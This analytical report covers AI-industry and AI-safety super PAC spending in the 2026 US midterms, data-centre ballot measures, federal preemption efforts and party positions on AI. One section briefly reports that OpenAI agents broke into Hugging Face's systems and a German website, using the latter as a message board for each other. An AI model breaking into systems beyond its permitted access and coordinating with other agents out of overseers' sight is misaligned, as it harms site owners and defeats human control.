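Crypto committees spent $64 million of the $74.7 million in a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. For three of the nine defeats (the Ohio and Texas Senate races and Wisconsin's 1st district), White's list includes only crypto money. The AI money she lists behind losing candidates comes to about $7.6 million, roughly a tenth of the total. That includes $960,000 that Public First, the network that wanted stricter AI rules, spent supporting Rhett Marques, a Republican in Alabama, so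 one of the "industry" defeats was also a defeat for Public First.

### Five close races

The table shows five of the races that Sataua described as the most competitive. The percentages come from her article published the day after the election, before officials had finished counting. The spending figures cover the whole cycle, so some of the money went to primaries.

| Race | Result | Leading the Future | Groups wanting stronger safeguards |
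|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Annie Andrews (D) beat Darline Graham (R), 51.1% to 46.7% | $4.8 million for Graham | None listed |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) beat Dan Osborn (independent), 50.3% to 43.7% | None listed | Public First: $274,000 for Ricketts |
| Florida's 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) beat Scott Singer (R), 51.5% to 46.4% | $260,000 for Moskowitz | Public First: $857,000 for Singer |
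| Montana's 1st district | Sam Forstag (D) beat Aaron Flint (R), 51.5% to 45.7% | $590,000 for Flint | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Don Davis (D) beat Laurie Buckhout (R), 50.1% to 46.8% | $509,000 for Buckhout | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout |

The AI industry spent far more on South Carolina's race than on any other competitive general election. By late October, groups that support the industry had spent more than three times as much on Graham as on any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Rouhandeh thought this had less to do with Graham's enthusiasm for AI than with the industry's urgent need to keep its allies. Counts of the spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, probably because trackers included different committees. Andrews made the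 money part of her campaign by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

The two networks backed opposing candidates in only one of the five races, Florida's. Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported the Republican, the opposite of what voters would expect if they saw Democrats as the party of AI safety. Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one, but its candidate lost by five points.

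In Nebraska, Public First could report a victory, but its money probably didn't matter much. White found that its network had supported Ricketts in his primary. In the general election, the crypto industry's Fairshake network spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about 50 times as much as Public First's network had spent supporting Ricketts.

Leading the Future's record in competitive races depends on which races count as competitive. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counted only South Carolina, which the network lost. Gage added Montana and North Carolina, which it also lost. Counting Florida's 25th district as well, as Sataua did, makes the record one win from four. All three records are poor, but they cover so few races that another 2% of voters switching sides in North Carolina would have made a noticeable difference.

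Public First did better overall, though it lost more races than its rival. Its Democrats won in Colorado's 8th district, Ohio's 7th and Pennsylvania's 7th, and Scott Wiener won in San Francisco. Four of its Republicans lost: Singer, Marques, Carlos De La Cruz in Texas's 35th district and Alex Mealer in Texas's 9th. Public First spent roughly $3.5 million on these four, including about $1.5 million on De La Cruz's primary and runoff, one of its largest investments. The total counts spending on Mealer only through late February, when it stood at $234,000. Leading the Future spent about $5.9 million on Graham, Flint and Buckhout.

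Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative, pro-industry group, supported four Republican Senate candidates, all of whom lost. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and smaller amounts in Iowa and Kansas. Its Kansas ad was unusual because it promoted AI. The ad warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit".

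### The national swing

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, according to Gage, and Hashim called the result the party's best since Watergate by some measures. In such a year, a committee's success depends mostly on how many Republicans it backed. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh, so their results were bound to look weak.

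The next table separates the two networks' candidates by party. It covers the general-election contests Gage names between candidates of different parties. It leaves out other safe seats, as well as Wiener, because his opponent was another Democrat.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Both | 4 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

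Public First, on the safety side, won half of these races and Leading the Future won a quarter, but the candidates' parties explain nearly all of the difference. Every Democrat won, whichever network had paid for the ads, and every Republican lost except Ricketts, who was not facing a Democrat. Someone who knew only the candidates' parties could have predicted 11 of the 12 results, and knowing which network supported them would not have improved the prediction.

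The same caution applies to the most impressive record of the night. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's, which Gage adds up to "11 for 11". Both groups opposed Jon Husted in Ohio, so the total covers ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Republicans lost 11 of the 12 competitive races that White listed. If each of the nine had an 11-in-12 chance of losing anyway, all nine would lose about 46% of the time. The true figure is higher, because a national swing moves many races together. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

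The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, so his race is better evidence of Guardrails Alliance's influence than the other nine. But it is only one race, and he could have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Some Democrats had objected to the group's strategy beforehand, warning that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

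Andrews's victory in South Carolina is the best case for AI having affected a major race, because she tied Graham to data centres and could cite the industry's spending as evidence. About one voter in 45 switching from Graham to Andrews would account for her whole lead, and a memorable nickname might conceivably have persuaded that many. But Democrats also won Republican Senate seats in Kansas, where White lists only $81,000 of AI money for the incumbent, and in Texas, where she lists none, so a Democrat could evidently win in a conservative state that year without a large AI donation to campaign against.

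A simple check would be to compare Graham's results with those of other Republicans on the same ballot. If she did worse, and especially if the gap was larger near proposed data centres, the attack probably worked. If she did about as well, the national mood is enough to explain her defeat.

### Whether AI moved votes

In the last week of the campaign, AI safety groups insisted that AI was a major issue, while industry-backed groups said their opponents were preparing to take credit for other people's victories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *Was this the AI election?* that the truth lies between these claims. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% chose AI as the country's most important problem.

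Such small groups could not have decided the races in the table. If 3% of voters chose mainly on AI and 80% of them supported the Democrat, they added 1.8 points to the Democrat's margin, and the closest of the five races was decided by 3.3 points. With the Times/Siena figure, the gain is at most 0.3 points. These estimates overstate the effect, since many of these voters would have chosen the Democrat anyway. Effects of this size could still have changed the result in a few much closer districts.

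In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, noted that more people said the same about corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They concluded that AI's influence on the congressional results is unclear. This conclusion carries some weight because their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which would have liked to report a decisive effect.

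Campaign staff acted as though the issue mattered. Hashim and colleagues reported that technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public guidance to outside groups for almost half of the key battleground races, focusing on tax breaks for data centre developers. One ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction. Campaigns test their messages, so these choices are better evidence than a pundit's opinion. Still, they show only that strategists, who sometimes copy one another, expected the subject to help.

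Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, went further and argued that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win. But Hashim concluded that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. They could both be right if AI influenced votes mainly through other issues, above all the cost of living. The size of the national swing, however, suggests that most of the winning Democrats would have won anyway.

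Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan was a more direct test of AI safety as a message. He called AI the most important issue going into the election and proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate it and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He beat Rogers, whom Alliance for a Better Future had supported. Nobody can say how many votes the ban won or lost him, because he also tied AI to jobs and affordability and it was an excellent year for Democrats like him. His victory shows that a candidate can call for a drastic measure against catastrophic risk and still win a statewide race in favourable conditions.

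### Data centres on the ballot

Voters were much clearer about data centres, siding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor describing some of the measures. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter. Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large computing companies that ask for tax breaks. Other places voted for temporary halts, in some cases to stop a particular project.

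These results lack the main weaknesses of the congressional ones, because voters were deciding on data centres directly and did not have to abandon their party to vote against one. Gage points out that left-wing critics of the AI companies and Trump supporters who distrust big technology firms were on the same side. However, the 41 places were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because enough residents are already angry, so the results can't show how a typical American town would vote.

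Votes against data centres are weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. Someone who fears that AI could escape human control has a reason to vote against a data centre, but so does someone who thinks AI is harmless and dislikes the noise. Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's polls suggest that practical reasons are more common, since most opponents cited electricity and water, and heavy users of AI objected almost as often as non-users.

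The remedy is also different. Edgewater's ban keeps a data centre out of the town, but the company can build it elsewhere, and the ban does not require anyone to test a model or report a dangerous incident. If enough places refused data centres, AI companies might have less computing power and develop new models more slowly, which some people who worry about catastrophic risk would welcome. But residents who voted for a ban because they wanted cheaper electricity were not necessarily voting to slow AI, and they might accept the same data centre if the company paid their bills.

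Pollsters could find out how much of the opposition is about AI by describing the same proposed building to two random halves of a sample, telling one half that it was for training AI and the other that it was for storing bank records and streaming films. If both halves opposed it equally, AI safety advocates could learn almost nothing about their own cause from the 40 victories. If the first half opposed it much more, dislike of AI would be part of the reason, although that could still be dislike of layoffs or chatbots rather than fear of catastrophe.

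### What the networks said about the night

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its leader, Brad Carson, said, "We showed our might." The first claim is partly fair, because Leading the Future lost the race it spent the most on and most of its other competitive races. Carson's claim is much harder to defend. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, its Democrats won in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, and the candidate it spent the most on had lost in June. The network had wanted to show it could elect supporters of AI safety in both parties, but it succeeded only with Democrats.

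Leading the Future did not claim victory, but said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that "2028 will show who actually cares". The network has the money to continue. It can also reasonably say that the close races were a small part of its work. If its aim was to have allies in both parties when Congress writes an AI law, the members it supported in safe seats are as useful to it as a new senator from South Carolina would have been. Most of them would have won without its help, though, so the totals overstate how much they owe it.

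Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already given a harsher verdict in October, before the general election defeats, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had done fairly well in the primaries by the usual measure, and Bores had lost, so Altman was probably thinking of the problems the money had caused, including a revolt among his own staff over Brockman's donations. He also had a reason to distance OpenAI from a super PAC that many people wrongly believed the company had funded.

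Guardrails Alliance stated its purpose most openly: "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic." It wants legislators to believe that accepting the AI industry's help will end their careers, which is the reverse of the crypto industry's deterrence strategy. Before the vote, its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that the test would be whether candidates who accepted that help lost and whether people clearly understood the money as a central factor. The second condition depends on what politicians believe about races like South Carolina's, and they may blame the money even if the national swing was the real cause. Guardrails Alliance therefore has as much reason to exaggerate the effect of AI money in 2026 as Fairshake had to take credit for Brown's defeat in 2024.

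## What the campaigns changed in party positions and AI law

By the end of November 2026, Congress had neither overridden state AI laws nor set safety rules for frontier developers. The campaigns may still have changed which bills politicians proposed or dropped and how they talked about AI. But alarming incidents at AI companies could have caused many of the same changes, so the order of events matters.

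### Attempts to override state laws

The table lists the main federal moves on preemption since mid-2025. The June draft comes from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the later entries and the executive actions come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Step | Consequence for state AI laws |
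|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Senate votes 99–1 against the moratorium | States remain free to regulate |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits, and loss of some federal money |
| March 20, 2026 | White House publishes a framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 4, 2026 | Two House members release a draft bill | Would override state laws for three years |
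| July 1, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposes a policy statement | Argues that some state rules conflict with federal regulation |
| November 19, 2026 | One of the two members explains a revised plan | Would let stricter state laws stand |

The Senate vote probably influenced the campaigns, since losing it gave Andreessen Horowitz a reason to fund Leading the Future. Neither donor network could have influenced the vote, because Leading the Future launched the month after it and Public First launched later.

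After the Senate refused to restrict state AI laws, Trump tried to do so through an executive order. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States whose AI rules counted as "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. That is a good reason to doubt that the order itself cancelled any of them, but a state could still decide that a law isn't worth a lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

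Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry had already bought influence with the administration, starting with large gifts to Trump's inauguration after the 2024 election. The timing fits that theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that companies gave money to a president who already agreed with them. In either case, the 2026 election ads had little to do with the executive order, which Trump signed before most of them ran.

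The election seems to have had its greatest effect on the House bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft. A safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with two of those three areas. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

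Trahan's November plan calls for "floor preemption", meaning that a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Comparing two laws can be difficult. Suppose the federal law required developers to report every theft of a frontier model's weights within seven days. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it requires a report of a theft only if someone dies or is injured. Which law protects people more could depend on who compares them, and on whether a court, for example, compares them clause by clause or as a whole.

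Trahan published the plan 16 days after Democrats won the House. Her party will control which bills reach the floor from January, so she has less need to offer preemption in exchange for Republican support. The change of majority best explains her stronger position. The AI networks contributed little to that change because they mostly stayed out of the close races.

A strict federal law is unlikely for now. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A broad preemption law would have to pass a Democratic House. If each side can block the other, SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force, which may be the election's most important effect on AI policy over the next two years. The courts could still change this, but as of late November no court had ruled on the administration's arguments, and the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

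### Looking for frightened legislators

Deterrence is hard to observe because legislators who drop an AI bill for fear of a super PAC have good reason to give a different explanation, and those who never write the bill don't have to give one.

Colorado is the clearest example of a state weakening an AI law in 2026. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with automated decisions in areas such as hiring, not with catastrophic risk. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits explain the change better than campaign money does, though the legislature had also amended the law before, so it may have had its own doubts.

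New York weakened the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after the super PAC Leading the Future announced its campaign against Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul had demanded the changes, and legislators got her to accept stricter terms than she first offered. In Utah, the White House put pressure on Doug Fiefia, who campaigned on having defied it. Neither case shows a legislator giving in to a super PAC.

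Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the New York race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. His account implies that the threat worked at first. But Calvin opposes the network and has a reason to want politicians to believe this, and as a lobbyist he is describing legislators' feelings secondhand.

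The rescue of Bores changed the calculation for a legislator considering an AI bill. Suppose she would lose two percentage points on average from the threat of an attack, as in the Fairshake example. If she thinks there is an even chance that allies would spend enough to cancel the attack, her expected loss falls to one point.

But Bores's allies could not have supported every candidate as heavily as they supported him. By Transformer's count, Public First's super PACs spent $15.0 million of their $26.4 million supporting him, which left $11.4 million for all other races. If Leading the Future had attacked five candidates like him at once, most would have had much less help. A state legislator with no national profile might therefore still reasonably fear an industry attack, even after the campaign against Bores became an embarrassment for the industry.

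Researchers could look for deterrence among state legislators who had worked on AI by comparing those preparing to run for Congress with those who were not. If the first group sponsored fewer AI bills after November 2025 and the second did not, fear of the super PAC would be a good explanation. But anyone running for Congress has less time to write bills, so researchers would also need to check whether the number of other bills the first group sponsored fell by as much.

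### Running against the money

Candidates can return a donation, but the most they can do about an independent expenditure is object to it in public. Lists of politicians who "took AI money" therefore often include people who had no say in the spending alongside people who welcomed it.

Some candidates chose to campaign against the AI industry's money. Fiefia did so in a Republican primary and won, as did Annie Andrews in South Carolina's Senate race. Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the industry "isn't proving politically toxic". That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that opposing the industry wins elections, since Bores made the same argument as loudly as anyone and lost.

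Outside groups also decided to use the AI industry's support against the candidates who had it. The super PAC Guardrails Alliance was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tomorrow Together, the Democratic group, spent $2.5 million on ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). Both men lost, which might make other politicians more careful about the industry's support, even though most Republicans in close races lost that night.

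The industry changed its behaviour sooner than politicians did. Leading the Future began in 2025 by threatening people who would "stifle innovation". After the New York primary, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Two days after the primary, it announced $600,000 for Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican who favoured the AI industry, so it was still rewarding its friends while avoiding another public punishment. The softer language required no concession from the network and does not show that it would accept strict rules.

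OpenAI's position changed more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators for regulation in 2023, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". By June 2026, according to Politico, the company supported stronger safety measures in the states and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Brad Carson of Public First said pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

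Carson may be partly right about the distancing, because the super PAC embarrassed the company. But OpenAI's employees also put pressure on Greg Brockman, and the internal messages that Lovely published are better evidence than Carson's word. The change in policy is harder to attribute, because Politico reported that the White House had also become more interested in regulating frontier models by June. OpenAI may have been preparing for rules it expected anyway.

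### The effect of one resignation

A series of events at AI companies led politicians to start talking much more openly about catastrophic risk in early September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate incident, the agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks without disclosing it.

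Irwin's headline shows how little Congress was doing then. The Senate was in recess until September 14. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about unsafe development practices, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had also worked at OpenAI.

Gioino (2026), in *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations*, credited Coxon's resignation with getting officials of both parties to speak up. A week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Bores said that 16 members of Congress had contacted him in about a week.

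The incidents and the resignation are by far the best explanation for the timing of the change. Public support for regulation cannot explain a change that sudden, because it had been high since at least early 2025 and had risen only slightly. The campaigns cannot easily explain it either, because the most expensive AI race had ended 11 weeks earlier and Congress had stayed quiet through the summer.

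The campaigns may have affected what happened next. Members of Congress who suddenly wanted advice on AI contacted Bores, a defeated state legislator, and many of them would not have heard of him if two super PAC networks hadn't spent heavily for and against him. Members may also have spoken more freely because they had seen what became of Leading the Future's threats, but nothing about the timing shows this.

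All this attention did not produce a law. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms, although a few senators were still trying. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) called agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year". Bores's interview with Fortune prompted a comparison with gun control. Most Americans have wanted stricter gun laws for decades, and close to 90% support background checks, but Congress rarely acts.

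### What Democrats disagree about

Nearly all the Democrats in this dispute want AI regulated, but they disagree about what the rules should prevent. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in early September to ban artificial superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, had published his own plan in June. *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's* (Janssen, 2026) described it as stricter than what Sanders had proposed by then. El-Sayed's plan came before the September alarm, so at least one candidate had taken a drastic position without being prompted by Coxon's warning.

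Bores wants Democrats to agree on a minimum programme first. On September 15 he and Anna Myers, his former chief of staff, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides. He told Fortune that its aim is "a shared floor of an agenda" (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). The group will work in 11 battleground states through organisations that Democrats already trust, and help them develop their own AI policies.

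That plan resembles how he passed the RAISE Act, which was supported by 55 organisations with interests ranging from frontier models to chatbots in schools. It is a sensible way to build a majority, but it may leave out the people most worried about catastrophe. A union, a parents' group and a safety researcher can all agree that companies should publish their tests, but a minimum that everyone accepts is unlikely to include stopping a company from training a more powerful model.

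Some writers on the left reject the alarm about AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. They also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might have financial reasons to slow down, because both were spending investors' money quickly. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a company can have a financial motive and still be right about a danger. Existing laws also mostly punish harm after it happens, so they would do little to prevent the kind of disaster that SB 1047's supporters had in mind.

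Democrats backed by the industry form another group, though not a very coherent one. Leading the Future spent money on more than 15 Democrats, including Ritchie Torres in New York and Jared Moskowitz in Florida. Some of them may prefer light regulation, while the network may have backed others simply because they held safe seats and would add to its list of winners. Their votes on Trahan's bill would be a better guide to their views than the ads. A member who backs floor preemption after getting the network's help would be voting against what its donors want.

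The party's likely presidential candidates have already begun responding to AI. Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) appeared ten days after Coxon's resignation. Bores told Fortune that seven major presidential contenders had spoken to him since his primary, so their interest started before the resignation. The primary probably explains some of that interest, or at least why they called Bores.

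### Republicans and "super intelligence"

Trump responded to the September alarm by praising the technology more. He told the United Nations on September 22 that he would encourage it and not rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). A week later he signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*). In October he called people who used the old term "the enemy". The order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*).

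Three days after his party's heavy losses in November, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", according to *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026). He also offered to work with states that wanted to expand the technology.

The new name makes the debate harder to follow. When Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence, he means future systems far more capable than people, while Trump's term covers all AI, including programs that sort job applications. Someone could agree with Trump that AI is good for the country and with Sanders that nobody should build a superhuman system, but their slogans make these positions sound contradictory.

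Neither the election nor the incidents seem to have moved Trump toward safety rules. His statements had little visible effect on his voters. In Navigator's October poll, taken after the UN speech and the order, 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation of AI.

Republican politicians are more divided than Trump's statements suggest. In July 2025, before any AI super PAC could reward or punish them, all but one of the senators who voted opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Hawley wants a federal AI bill, while Fiefia wants Utah to write its own rules. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) places Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, on the same side as Sanders in the growing backlash against AI.

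These Republicans resist the White House for different reasons, and not all of them support AI safety. A senator might vote for states' rights without worrying about rogue AI, and a populist who dislikes technology companies may not want a state agency to regulate them. They could still block a preemption law together.

Public First Action tried to enlarge this group with a $15 million project, announced in July, to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). Most Republican voters already wanted more regulation, so it was harder to persuade Republican officials to disagree with Trump than to persuade voters. Four of the Republicans that Public First supported lost in November, and a Republican official could easily conclude that its support was not worth a quarrel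 with the White House.

### State legislatures

State legislatures will keep writing most AI law as long as Congress cannot agree, so donors have a reason to spend in the states. Both sides and Meta did so in 2026. Chenoweth linked the growth in this spending to states leading on AI regulation for three years while Trump pushed to override them.

The national trackers are a poor guide to spending on state races. By mid-August, Tech Influence Watch had counted $107 million raised by AI-focused committees and $55.5 million spent in federal races. Not all of the remaining $51.5 million was available for state candidates, because committees also pay staff, save money and transfer it to each other. A proper total would have to combine reports from each state's election agency, and the agencies have different rules and deadlines.

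Money could have a larger effect in these races than in congressional ones. Fiefia's primary had about 7,300 votes in the incomplete count, compared with 107,890 in Manhattan. The $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores would pay for $100,000 campaigns against 81 state legislators. That might be a better way for the network to prevent another RAISE Act, and it would attract less national attention.

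Little is known about whether the 2026 spending has changed any state laws, since most of the winners have not yet taken their seats. Researchers could first test this in the 2027 sessions by comparing the votes of industry-backed legislators on AI bills with those of colleagues from similar districts who had no industry support, and by checking what each of them had said about AI before the spending began.

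### Preparing for 2028

Both networks intend to continue. Leading the Future said after its November defeats that it would, Stan reported, but it has not said publicly whom it will support or oppose.

The side that wants stronger rules has been more specific. Who Decides had raised $10 million by its launch and aims to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Fortune that it was not trying to outspend Leading the Future, and that he wished it had the resources. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that another Democratic group started a project in November to find ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the presidential election.

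Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026) quotes a Politico report that Carson is likely to run for president, with encouragement from donor groups that share his views. Politico described AI safety advocates as emboldened by the midterms, in which many Democrats won while campaigning against data centres and big technology companies. The advocates may be reading too much into those wins, since Democrats won almost everywhere.

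A presidential campaign would let Carson press his rivals on AI before a national audience, even if he had little chance of winning. But it would cause problems for Public First. He could not keep directing a super PAC that spent money on his race, because its spending would no longer be independent. The network has also spent a year telling Republicans that AI safety is not a Democratic cause, which will be harder to believe if its best-known leader is running for the Democratic nomination.
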